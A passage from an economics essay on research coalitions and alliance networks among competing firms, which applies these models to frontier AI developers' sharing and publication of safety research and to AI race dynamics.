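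Payments between partners allow a different pattern, the *star*, in which one central firm has links to all the others and they have none among themselves. At f = 10, no links would form without payments, but a central firm can pay each of the other seven about 2.7 to cover the part of the cost that the link does not repay. It then earns 34.9, slightly more than the 32.1 it would earn with no links in the industry. Its partners earn only 18.8 each, but a partner would not gain by cutting its link, because the central firm would still have the other six. One firm can thus come to dominate an industry of initially identical firms.

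### Research effort after the links form

In these examples, each link saves a firm the same amount, however many partners it has. In *R&D Networks*, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2001) model firms that form links, then choose how much research to do, then compete for customers. Each firm's partners receive all of its research results.

A firm that competes with its research partners has a reason to do less research. In the model in *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, 2025), if a firm with d partners does research that lowers its unit cost by 1, each partner's unit cost also falls by 1, so the firm's own output rises by only (N − d)/(N + 1), where N is the number of firms. With eight firms, the increase is 8/9 for a firm with no partners and 1/9 for a firm with seven.

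Let research that cuts unit cost by e cost a firm φe², and let A be the gap between the price at which buyers stop buying and the unit cost before any research. If every firm has d partners, each firm's research is

e = A(N − d) / ((N + 1)²φ − (N − d)(d + 1))

Each firm's unit cost falls by (d + 1)e, because it uses its own result and those of its d partners. More partners mean more results but less research behind each of them. The total saving is largest when a firm has links to about half its rivals. With eight firms, A = 50 and φ = 12, the figures are:

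| Partners of each firm | Research by each firm (e) | Fall in unit cost | Profit of each firm | Total gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 29.3 | 1,239 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 30.9 | 1,272 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 31.6 | 1,283 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 31.7 | 1,279 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 31.3 | 1,255 |

When every firm has seven partners, costs fall no further than when nobody cooperates, though the firms spend far less on research. If all firms have the same number of partners, buyers and firms together do best when that number is four, and the firms alone do best when it is five.

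The complete network is nonetheless stable. If two of the eight firms cut their link, each one's profit would fall from 31.3 to 30.5, so neither has a reason to. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez prove this stability for identical firms in general, and conclude that strong rivals may form more links than is good for them collectively. According to Heydari and colleagues, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez could show only for a four-firm industry that no other network in which all firms have the same number of partners is stable. The model is too hard to solve for larger industries because each link also affects the firms outside it. Large differences in research ability can make the complete network unstable.

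The problem arises because the firms compete. If they sell in separate markets, a partner's lower costs do not hurt them, and the complete network is best for the firms and for society. *The Effects of Connectivity, Proximity and Market Structure on R&D Networks* similarly finds that more links raise research effort when competition is weak and lower it when products are close substitutes.

### What real alliances show

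Even if firms with many partners do a lot of research, the partners may not be the cause, because firms with good laboratories may attract more partners. It is also hard to distinguish how much one firm's research helps another from how much it takes away the other's customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects for American firms between 1980 and 2001 by measuring how close firms were in technology and how close they were in the products they sold.

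König, Liu and Zenou (2019) included both effects in a model of research alliances in which partners lower one another's costs while competing. *Network Data* (2019) summarizes their main policy conclusion, that the best research subsidies depend on how spillovers spread through the network. Their model treated the existing links as fixed, so it could not show how firms would change partners in response to a subsidy.

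In *Network Formation with Local Complements and Global Substitutes*, Hsieh, König and Liu (2018) let firms choose both their partners and their output. At times a firm can change its output, or a pair can form or end a partnership. Firms usually take the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes. Each possible combination of partnerships and outputs therefore has a long-run probability, and the economists used these probabilities to find the spillovers, rivalry and link costs that best fit what firms had done.

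The sample combines two databases of research alliances with company accounts and patents, and each alliance is assumed to have lasted five years. It covers 1,014 firms with 428 collaborations in 2006. The estimated effect of a partner's research was 0.0230, and the effect of a rival's research was 0.0001 in the opposite direction. A partner that is also a competitor therefore helps a firm far more than it harms it. But a firm has many more rivals than partners. The sample has 256 drug companies, and at these rounded values, the other 255 together would harm a drug company about as much as one partner helps it.

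The spillover estimate held up in narrower samples. For 347 chemical and drug companies, three methods of calculation gave estimates between 0.0266 and 0.0312. For 165 American manufacturers, the estimate was 0.0368. It rose to 0.0480 when the economists used differences in research tax credits to correct for the possibility that better firms both do more research and attract partners. Partnerships cost less between firms in the same industry or the same country.

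The main weakness is missing data. The economists could find accounts for only about a quarter of the firms in the alliance databases, so many partnerships dropped out of the sample. Even allowing for the missing partnerships, the network was far from complete. The 1,014 firms made more than 513,000 possible pairs, and fewer than one in a thousand was linked. Many of those firms had little to offer one another, but links were also rare among the 347 chemical and drug companies, where only 139 of about 60,000 pairs were linked. The assumption that links are free therefore fits real industries poorly. Hsieh and colleagues find that a well-connected core surrounded by firms with few links fits better.

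They also conclude that firms form too few links, whereas Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez warn of too many. The difference comes largely from when firms choose their research. In Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's model, a firm chooses its research before its output and expects better-equipped partners to take its customers, so it does less research as it gains partners. In the later model, a firm chooses research and output together, and its research rises in proportion to its output. More links therefore do not discourage research, and firms form too few because they ignore the benefits to buyers and to their partners' other partners. The estimates assume the later model, so they do not show which model is right.

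### Which partnerships to subsidize

The choice matters for policy because subsidizing partnerships would do harm if firms already had too many. The published version of this work, *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks*, favors subsidizing selected pairs of firms, but the list of pairs has changed between versions.

Hsieh and colleagues (2018) reported that the largest gains typically came from pairs of firms with few or no other partners. They estimated that subsidizing a link between Exelixis, a drug discovery company, and Colgate-Palmolive would raise the total gain to society by 0.94 percent. *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in Dynamic R&D Networks* (König, Liu and Hsieh, 2021) used a larger sample of 1,738 firms and ranked pairs of drug companies, but there large firms with many partners came first. Novartis and Pfizer, with 19 and 16 partners, headed the list,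 and subsidizing their collaboration would bring a gain of about 4.8 times the subsidy's cost. Across the 20 best pairs, the gain ranged from 2.9 to 5.1 times the cost.

The later analysis also allowed for unobserved differences in how easily firms collaborate, which reduced the estimated spillover from 0.0174 to 0.0099. A government could reasonably conclude from these studies that some partnerships deserve much more support than others, but it should be cautious about relying on any one ranking. The best-ranked pairs are also large competitors, so a subsidy for their joint research would need a check that they do not use the collaboration to coordinate prices.

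*Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) applies a similar approach to American patent deals between 1980 and 2014. It links two firms if they made at least one deal in those years. This measure includes exchanges that never became a formal alliance, but it counts a single sale in the 1980s as much as a long partnership.

### Partnerships among AI developers

Frontier AI developers have also begun to cooperate in pairs. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. They did not need the consent of Google or any other developer, which a coalition might have required.

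The network models predict that such agreements will spread if they require few resources and partners keep one another's methods confidential. A developer that a group would have refused needs only one member willing to work with it. A coalition that wanted to keep a rival out would therefore have to forbid its members from signing separate agreements.

Testing a competitor's unreleased model is costly, however, because the two companies have to protect the model from theft, agree on what each may publish, and assign staff who could be working on products. For all eight developers in an industry to test one another's models, they would need 28 agreements, and each developer would have to manage seven. The costly-link model then predicts one group of developers that all test one another's models, while the rest have no testing partners. An independent testing body could connect all eight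 with eight agreements, like the center of a star. Developers would also have less reason to fear sharing with it, because it would not sell AI models.

Chip and cloud deals fit these models less well. A chipmaker with many AI customers looks like the center of a star, but Goyal and Joshi study links between competitors, and a chipmaker usually doesn't compete with the developers it supplies. Google is an exception because it supplies computing to Anthropic and also sells rival models. But Google's main return is payment for the computing, whereas a research link lowers both partners' costs. A count of such deals would therefore be weak evidence of whether developers are willing to share research.

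Developers with more testing partners might also each invest less in new tests. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's model predicts this for tests that help sell a product, because every improvement would also reach competitors. That reason is weaker for tests of rare catastrophic risks, though a developer might still leave the work to its partners.

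## Unequal firms and the choice of partners

Most of the firms in the models so far were identical, so the main question was how many would join a coalition. Real competitors differ in know-how, size and money, and a firm that is ahead cares who its partners are. It usually gives a weaker partner more than it gets back, and then has to compete with the partner it has strengthened.

### What a leader gives and what it gets

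Suppose a leader, a near rival and a laggard sell identical products under the Cournot rule. Buyers stop buying at a price of 100, and a firm without know-how has a unit cost of 60. The leader's know-how lowers its unit cost by 12, the near rival's by 8 and the laggard's by 3.

If the weaker firms know only what the leader already knows, the leader gains nothing by sharing with them and makes its competitors stronger, so it refuses to partner with either. The near rival refuses the laggard for the same reason, and no coalition forms.

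Now suppose that each firm knows different methods and that the savings add up when firms pool them. Sharing is free and nothing leaks. Profits are then:

| Who shares | Leader | Near rival | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 264 | 150 | 53 |
| Leader and near rival | 371 | 371 | 5 |
| Leader and laggard | 240 | 72 | 240 |
| Near rival and laggard | 182 | 156 | 156 |
| All three | 248 | 248 | 248 |

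The leader invites the near rival, which accepts because both firms do best as a pair. They turn away the laggard, even though it would earn 248 inside the coalition and earns 5 outside it.

When two of N firms exchange know-how, a firm that gives methods worth g to its partner and receives methods worth r changes its output by (N·r − g)/(N + 1). The exchange raises its profit if r is more than g/N. The leader gives 12, so with three firms it needs more than 4 in return. It therefore gains from an exchange with the near rival, which offers 8, but not with the laggard, which offers 3. A leader can profit from a partner that knows much less than it does, as long as enough of what the partner knows is new to the leader.

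The leader's decision also depends on what its rivals would do without it. Suppose a competition authority allowed every coalition except the two-firm coalition of the leader and the near rival. The leader would prefer no sharing (264) to a coalition with both rivals (248). But the near rival and the laggard would gain by teaming up, which would leave the leader with 182. A leader that expects this joins the coalition of three.

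### Two firms or all three

Clark and Sand (2006) studied three unequal firms that share technology but set their own research budgets. When partners simply received one another's advances, the two most efficient firms formed a coalition and left out the third. *Endogenous technology sharing in R&D intensive industries* (Sand and Clark, 2010) presents a later version in which the partners' advances complement one another, and either the same two firms or all three form a coalition. Complementary knowledge therefore seems to give the least efficient firm a chance of joining.

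In the example above, the leader and the near rival each save 20 as a pair, and the laggard saves 3 alone. By the doubling test for identical firms, the pair gains from admitting the laggard only if the combined saving exceeds 2 × 20 − 3, or 37. The laggard's methods would have to add more than 17 to the pool, though they are worth only 3 on their own. That could happen if the laggard had a component that the other firms lacked and that made their methods work much better.

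Leakage can also get the laggard admitted once firms choose how much research to do. In Atallah (2005), *Partner Selection in R&D Cooperation*, three firms start with unit costs of 50, 100 and 150 in a market where buyers stop buying at a price of 1,000. Partners share everything and set their research budgets together, while outsiders receive a share β of the results. Atallah's equations give these profits:

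| Coalition | Share that leaks (β) | Leader | Near rival | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and near rival | 0 | 76,595 | 51,226 | 29,439 |
| Leader and near rival | 0.4 | 76,389 | 51,128 | 30,308 |
| Leader and near rival | 0.6 | 76,279 | 51,067 | 30,625 |
| Leader and near rival | 0.9 | 76,102 | 50,958 | 30,954 |
| All three | Any | 76,317 | 51,104 | 30,891 |

When less than about half of the research leaks, the leader and the near rival prefer to exclude the laggard. When more leaks, the laggard learns so much anyway that they prefer to include it, with all three sharing fully and planning their research together. But when the share that leaks, β, is above about 0.83, the laggard prefers to stay outside and let the other two do the work. The outcome then depends on bargaining, and Atallah expects the laggard to give in if it cannot persuade the others to go ahead without it.

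These differences are small. Even when no knowledge leaks, admitting the laggard would reduce the leader's profit by less than half a percent, because research changes costs only slightly in this market. A modest side benefit, or a modest cost of coordinating a third partner, could reverse the decision.

If only two firms can cooperate, the leader prefers the near rival when leakage (β) is low, but the laggard when β is above about 0.65. The near rival is the more dangerous competitor, and excluding it keeps that rival's costs higher.

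Atallah finds that society, meaning buyers and firms together, always does best when all three firms cooperate. Sand and Clark find that society does better when only the pair cooperates, if the firms' initial costs are high enough. They also find that the industry does less research under the coalition that forms than it would under any other arrangement.

### When anyone may join

Under open membership, as in Belleflamme's four-firm example, the firm that benefits least may still stay outside. All four join only if this firm gains at least a quarter as much from each additional member as the other three gain on average. With N firms, the fraction is 1/N, the same as in the exchange between two firms.

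Firms may also disagree about what the coalition should work on. Belleflamme models two possible coalitions, such as the sponsors of two technical standards, and gives each firm a preference between 0 and 1 for the second over the first. In this model, a stable arrangement always exists. If both coalitions form, every member of a coalition favors it more strongly than any non-member does. With four firms whose average preference is 0.5, the industry must split if one firm's preference is below 0.29 and another's is above 0.71. If the firms are ranked by preference and each differs from the next by at most 1/7, all four end up in one coalition.

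That model leaves out a firm's wish to avoid its closest competitors. Belleflamme cites a study of the two Unix alliances of 1988, in which Axelrod and colleagues assumed that a company wants to join a large alliance but not one that contains its close rivals. Their model reproduced the actual alliances well.

### Selling access to a research advantage

A leader that can charge for its knowledge has much more reason to share it. *Bargaining over R&D Technology in Open Innovation* (Lee and Jindapon, 2024) models a research race in which one firm, the leader, has a better research method. Before the race, the leader can license the method to any number of rivals for a fixed fee, a share of the prize if the licensee wins, or both. The firms then compete separately, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. The leader always profits from licensing to at least one rival.

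Suppose three firms compete for a prize worth 100 and effort costs the two weaker firms twice as much as it costs the leader. Without licensing, the leader expects a net gain of 36 and each rival expects 4. If the leader gave its method away, each firm would expect only 11.1. But if the firms bargain as equals, both rivals take a licence and promise the leader 40 percent of the prize if they win. The leader's expected gain rises to 46.7 and each rival's to 6.7. All three gain because the total cost of the race falls from 56 to 40.

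With five firms and equal bargaining power, the leader chooses a single partner. It expects a payoff of 39.8 with one licensee, 38.8 with four and 30.9 with none. Once two firms have the better method, the other three give up. A leader that can dictate terms licenses all four other firms, because it can take nearly all of the licensees' gains.

These results depend on the fees. A share of the prize is easy to collect when the prize is a patent, but it is harder to work out how much of an ordinary product's profit came from a rival's research method.

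### When one firm has less money

Firms may also join a venture because they cannot afford enough research alone. In Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), *Research Joint Ventures*, two firms choose among many approaches to an innovation, only one of which works. Each firm has a limited budget and pays interest on anything it borrows. Competing firms often try the same approaches. A joint venture avoids this duplication and can spend the money it saves on approaches that neither firm would have tried.

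If product-market competition is weak, the venture makes innovation more likely even when borrowing is cheap. If competition is strong, each firm has more to gain from innovating alone, so the venture makes innovation more likely only when borrowing is expensive enough. It can do so while spending less in total. The budget can also represent researchers' time or laboratory capacity.

Brunner and colleagues give both firms the same budget. A small example shows what changes when the budgets differ. Suppose there are ten approaches, each costing about 1, and both firms start with the cheapest. Before research costs, each firm earns 20 if neither succeeds and 30 if both succeed. If only one succeeds, it earns 40 and the other earns 10.

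With budgets of 4 each, the firms separately try the same four approaches and expect 24 each. If they pool their budgets, they can try eight and expect 28 each, so both want the venture. With budgets of 6 and 2, the richer firm expects 30 alone and the poorer one 18. Pooling still gives them 28 each, so the richer firm refuses. The poorer firm would gain 10, more than enough to cover the richer firm's loss of 2, but it has no spare cash. It would have to promise a share of its later profits, much like the licensees in Lee and Jindapon's model.

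Sovinsky (2022), whom Brunner and colleagues cite, finds that firms short of capital are more likely to join research joint ventures. This fits the poorer firm's side of the example but does not show that richer firms want such partners.

### Who joins with whom

American evidence suggests that unequal firms tend to avoid each other as research partners. Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007), in *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS*, used data on research joint ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act, a US law on joint research. Their statistical model estimates how firms behave inside and outside a venture, and accounts for the fact that firms choose whether to join. They found that differences in size discourage firms from forming ventures and that sharing costs is an important reason to join.

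An earlier version of their theory, which Atallah summarizes, explains why a large firm might refuse a joint venture. The venture preserves the existing cost gap between the partners, whereas separate research widens it. The low-cost firm therefore prefers to work alone if the gap is large and the products are close substitutes, while the high-cost firm always wants the venture.

For Europe, Hernan Gonzalez, Marín and Siotis (2003), in *An empirical evaluation of the determinants of Research Joint Venture Formation*, used a large database of ventures to estimate each firm's probability of joining one. They used a logit model, which relates a firm's characteristics to its odds of joining. Larger firms and firms that had joined before were more likely to take part, as were firms in industries with more research, more concentration or more spillovers.

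The supplementary regressions cover only industries with exact data on how long results take to leak or on how well patents work. The coefficients on the logarithm of firm size are 0.64 and 0.61, so doubling a firm's size raises its odds of joining by a little over half. Firms were less likely to join where results took longer to leak. The effect of concentration was not distinguishable from zero in these smaller samples, so it is less certain than the effect of size.

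This European study shows which firms join but not which partners they join with, so large firms could be joining one another, or each could be working with several small ones. In *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures*, Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues (2002) looked at pairs of firms in Eureka, a European program for industrial research, and found that the gains from a venture were largest when the partners were moderately unequal.

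Their explanation is that inequality has two opposite effects. A firm that is far ahead would rather keep a discovery to itself, which reduces the gain from sharing. But if both firms run similar projects, closing one laboratory saves money, and if the remaining laboratory fails, partners that were unequal to begin with lose less profit than equal partners would. Most of the pairs in ventures made competing products. Barba Navaretti and colleagues argue that firms with complementary products often have reason to share results without a venture, since each benefits when the other's product improves.

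Partners in the Eureka ventures were somewhat more alike than other pairs but still very unequal on average. The program's entry rules may have affected who took part, although Barba Navaretti and colleagues think the ventures mostly reflect market incentives. Unequal partners were also common elsewhere. Atallah cites a study by Kesteloot and Veugelers of 668 alliances between 1986 and 1991. Only one partner was on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 500 largest companies in 36 percent of all the alliances and 48 percent of the research alliances.

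Part of the disagreement may come from using size to measure what a partner can offer. A small biotechnology company may have knowledge that a large drug company lacks, while two large firms may know much the same things. Atallah also cites Mowery's finding that large aerospace firms prefer specialized partners that cannot threaten their leadership. These partners are smaller, but they bring new knowledge and take few customers.

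### Leading AI developers and open-weight laggards

By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by 93 days on 3 December 2026. That lag indicates how far ahead the leaders are, but not how much a laggard knows that they don't, because two developers can reach the same score by different methods. If five competitors differed only in know-how, the exchange rule would require the laggard's new methods to be worth more than a fifth of what the leader gave it. A laggard only a few weeks behind would fail this test if it had mostly rediscovered the leader's methods, while one further behind could pass if it had a much cheaper way to train models.

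The leader also loses less by sharing a method when the lag is short. If a laggard would find the method by itself in three months, sharing it gives away only three months of advantage, much less than if the method would otherwise stay secret for years.

A laggard's safety knowledge is most useful where its experience differs from the leader's. Developers of open-weight models, for example, have to consider what happens when strangers retrain a model to remove its safeguards, a problem that a closed developer faces mainly if someone steals its model. But new dangers that come with greater capability are likely to appear first in the leader's models, so a laggard may have little to teach about them. The leader can also download an open-weight model and study its weaknesses without admitting the developer to a coalition, though it cannot get the developer's failed experiments, training data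 or unpublished methods that way.

The leader may want a laggard to use its safety methods even if the leader gets nothing in return, because an accident with the laggard's model could hurt the whole industry. In the three-firm example, suppose the leader and the near rival are already partners, and the leader gives the laggard a safety method that also lowers the laggard's unit cost by 1. The leader's profit then falls by about 9.6. If an accident would cost the leader 500, sharing the method still raises its expected profit as long as the method makes an accident at least 2 percentage points less likely.

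Many safety methods raise costs instead. They take staff time, delay a release or make a model refuse some profitable work. The leader gains twice if the laggard adopts such a method, because accidents become less likely and a competitor's costs rise. But the laggard has less reason to adopt it, and may suspect that the leader recommends it for commercial reasons. The leader may therefore have to pay for the extra testing as well as share the method for free.

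Some methods also do not work for open-weight models. A closed developer can screen requests, watch for misuse and suspend accounts on its own service, but someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer can leave out all of these protections. A leader therefore has the most reason to give an open-weight laggard methods that work before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or testing what a model can do after retraining.

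## Open publication of safety research and the reason to stay outside

A leader that wants laggards to use its safety methods can publish them. Publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes, and it makes working with foreign developers easier because American export controls mostly don't apply to published research. But a developer that can read the research for free has little reason to join the coalition that pays for it. Publishing brings the spillover rate for safety knowledge close to 1, the level at which only three of the ten firms in Poyago-Theotoky's model would stay in a coalition.

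Results that only members can read are what economists call a club good. One member's use doesn't reduce what is available to the others, but members can exclude outsiders. Publishing the results makes them a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a developer pays the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

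A developer gains by joining a coalition that publishes everything only if

E + L × d > C

Here E is the value of the benefits reserved for members, and L is what the developer would lose if an accident happened anywhere in the industry. d is how much the developer's own extra research lowers the chance of an accident, and C is the cost of membership, including dues and staff time. The other members' results don't appear in the condition because the developer gets them whether it joins or not. If the coalition kept its results closed, their value would also appear on the left side.

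Suppose there are eight developers, an accident would cost each of them 1,000, and membership costs 10. The chance of an accident is 10 percent if nobody joins, and each member's contribution removes a fifth of the remaining risk.

| Members already | Chance of an accident | Fall if one more joins (points) | Value of that fall to the newcomer | Members-only benefits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
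| 0 | 10.0% | 2.00 | 20.0 | None |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.02 | 10.2 | None |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.1% | 0.42 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Without members-only benefits, four developers join and four stay outside. Each outsider then has an expected loss of 41. If all eight joined, each would bear 26.8, including its dues, so even the outsiders would be better off. But any one of them could then save 10 by leaving, and its expected loss would rise by only 4.2.

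A developer with much more to lose might contribute without any reward. If it would lose 2,500 in an accident, even the eighth contribution is worth 10.5 to it. Blomquist and colleagues similarly say that powerful states may provide a public good for their own reasons, whatever others do.

### What a coalition can still withhold

A coalition that publishes its methods can offer members threat reports, computing time and access to tests. It can also offer them an early look at the results, a say in choosing the research and a reputation for taking safety seriously.

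These rewards change as the coalition grows. Once every developer has joined, early access gives none of them a lead, but one that left would fall behind the rest. Each member also has less influence. The reputational reward may grow, because customers and regulators are more likely to notice an outsider when most developers belong. An outsider could still earn much the same reputation by adopting the published methods and having an independent tester confirm that it has done so.

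The practical value of shared incident reports is hard to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, very few details of how it works are public, so a developer outside the Forum can't easily judge what it is missing.

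### When one developer's accident hurts the others

In the standard models, a firm loses when a rival uses its results for free. But it may gain when rivals use its safety research, because an accident at one developer could bring strict rules for all of them, drive customers away from AI or cause a disaster that harms everyone. Part of the purpose of the research is then for rivals to use it.

Suppose each of eight developers has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, and any accident costs every developer 500. One of them finds a method that halves the chance at any developer that uses it. Each additional user then reduces each developer's expected loss by 2.5. If keeping the method secret would bring the finder 6 in extra sales, it gains by publishing as long as at least three of its seven rivals adopt the method. If all seven do, the finder's expected loss falls by 17.5.

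Competitors have a commercial reason to help prevent a developer's accident only if the accident would hurt them more than it helps them. If customers would leave that developer for its competitors, each competitor might gain 10 in sales and lose only 5 from stricter rules, so it would have no such reason. The case for publication is therefore strongest for catastrophes and weakest for everyday failures that customers blame on one company.

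*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that developers release small models that resemble their large ones, and argues that the tools and safeguards outsiders build on the small models would also work on the large ones. A developer that publishes its safety methods could also benefit from outside improvements in this way.

A developer that is glad to publish a finished method may still be unwilling to pay for the research behind it. In the example, the developer that finds the method gains 2.5 from using it and 17.5 from its rivals' use, so it would spend up to 20 on the research. The eight developers together gain 160. A project that costs 30 is therefore worthwhile for the industry but not for any single developer. Even if it cost 15, each developer would prefer to wait for another to pay. Because the developers don't count harm to the public, the shortfall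 in research is even larger.

Sales don't fully solve this problem even for ordinary errors, such as a customer-service chatbot giving bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses. Safer models save these businesses money, so they pay higher fees, and the developer has a reason to invest in safety even if it isn't liable for accidents. But the fees capture only part of the benefit, so the developer may invest too little. The model excludes catastrophes, where the developer would probably capture an even smaller share of the benefit.

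One remedy is to tie membership to something developers must have anyway, such as insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that legally requiring developers to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer they own together, would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. Each developer could still read the results freely, but none could avoid helping to pay for the research.

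### What models of AI races add

Published safety research can also change how fast developers move. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a 2022 model in which a safety breakthrough that everyone knows about can leave AI systems as dangerous as before, because companies take more risk to beat their rivals once a given level of performance becomes safer. The breakthrough reliably helps if companies are already pushing performance as far as is practical, since they cannot use the extra safety to move faster. If they were holding back out of caution, only a large improvement is sure to help.

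*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example of a similar effect. Three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. At full speed they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations.

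If safety research taught developers 25 percent more each month and they kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the developers respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. If publishing safety methods has a similar effect, it would still reduce the danger, but by less than if developers kept the same speed.

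Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that faster safety progress can encourage restraint. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle. Faster safety progress therefore lets firms advance more quickly without risking disaster, so they give up less by showing restraint.

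Suppose profits grow by 5 percent a year when both firms advance at full speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety. If safety advances at a fifth of full speed, Fudenberg and Koh's condition implies that the risk must be above 4 percent a year for both firms to do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing. If safety advances at four fifths of full speed, the threshold falls to 1 percent. But each firm may still race because it expects the other to, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

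In Gan's model, better safety knowledge reduces how much danger a delay would remove, so developers have less reason to wait, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the speed at which they can advance safely. Published research could have both effects, and which is larger probably depends on whether developers would otherwise have slowed down.

Neither model lets developers choose how much safety research to do, so neither tests free-riding directly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the rate of safety learning as given and leaves investment in it to later work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, however, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when the industry's resources are split among more firms. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lists sharing insights between competitors as a question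 for further research.

### Having a method and using it

A published method protects nobody until developers apply it. Applying it may require specialist staff and computing power, and may make the model slower or less useful. Blomquist and colleagues note that the expertise needed to apply safety knowledge is concentrated in a few institutions. Unlike a published paper, these experts can't be available to every developer at once.

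*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives a simple way to model the gap between having published research and being able to use it, although its formula is for work that adapts a model to a customer's needs, not for safety research. When one developer discloses a share η of this work, a rival's cost of doing the same work is divided by 1 + γη, where γ measures how well the disclosed work fits the rival's model. Full disclosure halves the rival's cost if γ is 1 but cuts it by only a fifth if γ is 0.25.

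An outsider that could use a method may still decide against it. In the earlier example, the method saves an outsider 2.5 in expected losses. If applying it would cost the outsider 4 in lost performance, the outsider won't apply it, even though the eight developers together would gain 20. The other seven could profitably pay it the missing 1.5, but each would prefer that the others paid.

Because results are hard to apply, the coalition could publish every method and reserve practical help for members, such as engineers who adapt the method to a particular model. This would give outsiders without good safety teams more reason to join, though those with good teams would still have little. The members would have to accept that some outsiders will use the methods badly.

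An open-weight developer that fully adopts a published safeguard may still get much less protection from it than a closed developer does, because users can remove the safeguard by retraining the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

### What developers publish and what others adopt

The leading American developers publish a good deal of safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. It could not count unpublished work, and notes that companies may hold back research that would help competitors.

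In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, but the count missed many safety posts on a separate Anthropic website. Readers also objected that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, so safety's share of published work is a poor guide to its share of all research. Finke reports hearing from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that permission to publish was harder to get there, which is second-hand evidence that some results go unpublished.

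Other researchers read this work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. In that field, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than leading universities. But a citation doesn't show that another developer has applied a method to its own models.

Evidence on adoption is less direct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers' safety practices using evidence up to June 2026.

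| Developer | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

All nine developers could read the same published research, so access alone doesn't produce similar practices. Nationality doesn't explain the gap either, since the three failing developers are American, Chinese and French. The index credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products, and Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about how its models misbehave. But it recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all release open-weight models, publish a full safety framework, a plan for identifying and handling serious risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,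 Meta and xAI have published theirs, which the other four could copy.

These grades partly measure openness, so a developer that applied others' methods without disclosing it would get little credit. The grades therefore support the claim that publication doesn't ensure good practice more strongly than the claim that outsiders ignore published research.

### The case for sharing only among members

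Some results are dangerous to publish. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards helps attackers until developers fix the weakness, so wider access can make an accident more likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* recommends reporting such attacks quickly to the developer concerned, and telling the public once it is safe to do so. A coalition could follow the same order, first warning any affected developer, including non-members.

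Other safety research makes models more capable. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents and helps sell the model. Blomquist and colleagues describe the conflict this creates between spreading safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. Firms also have a commercial reason to keep such research secret. If keeping the method in the earlier example secret were worth 20 in sales instead of 6, its finder would withhold it even if all seven rivals would adopt it.

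In Gan's model, full publication of capability research would slow the race, which complicates this objection. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. The three developers would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. But if developers delay publication or keep research private, they have a reason to race again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without publishing their own. Publishing a few safety papers that happen to improve capability falls far short of full publication, so it may strengthen rivals without slowing anyone.

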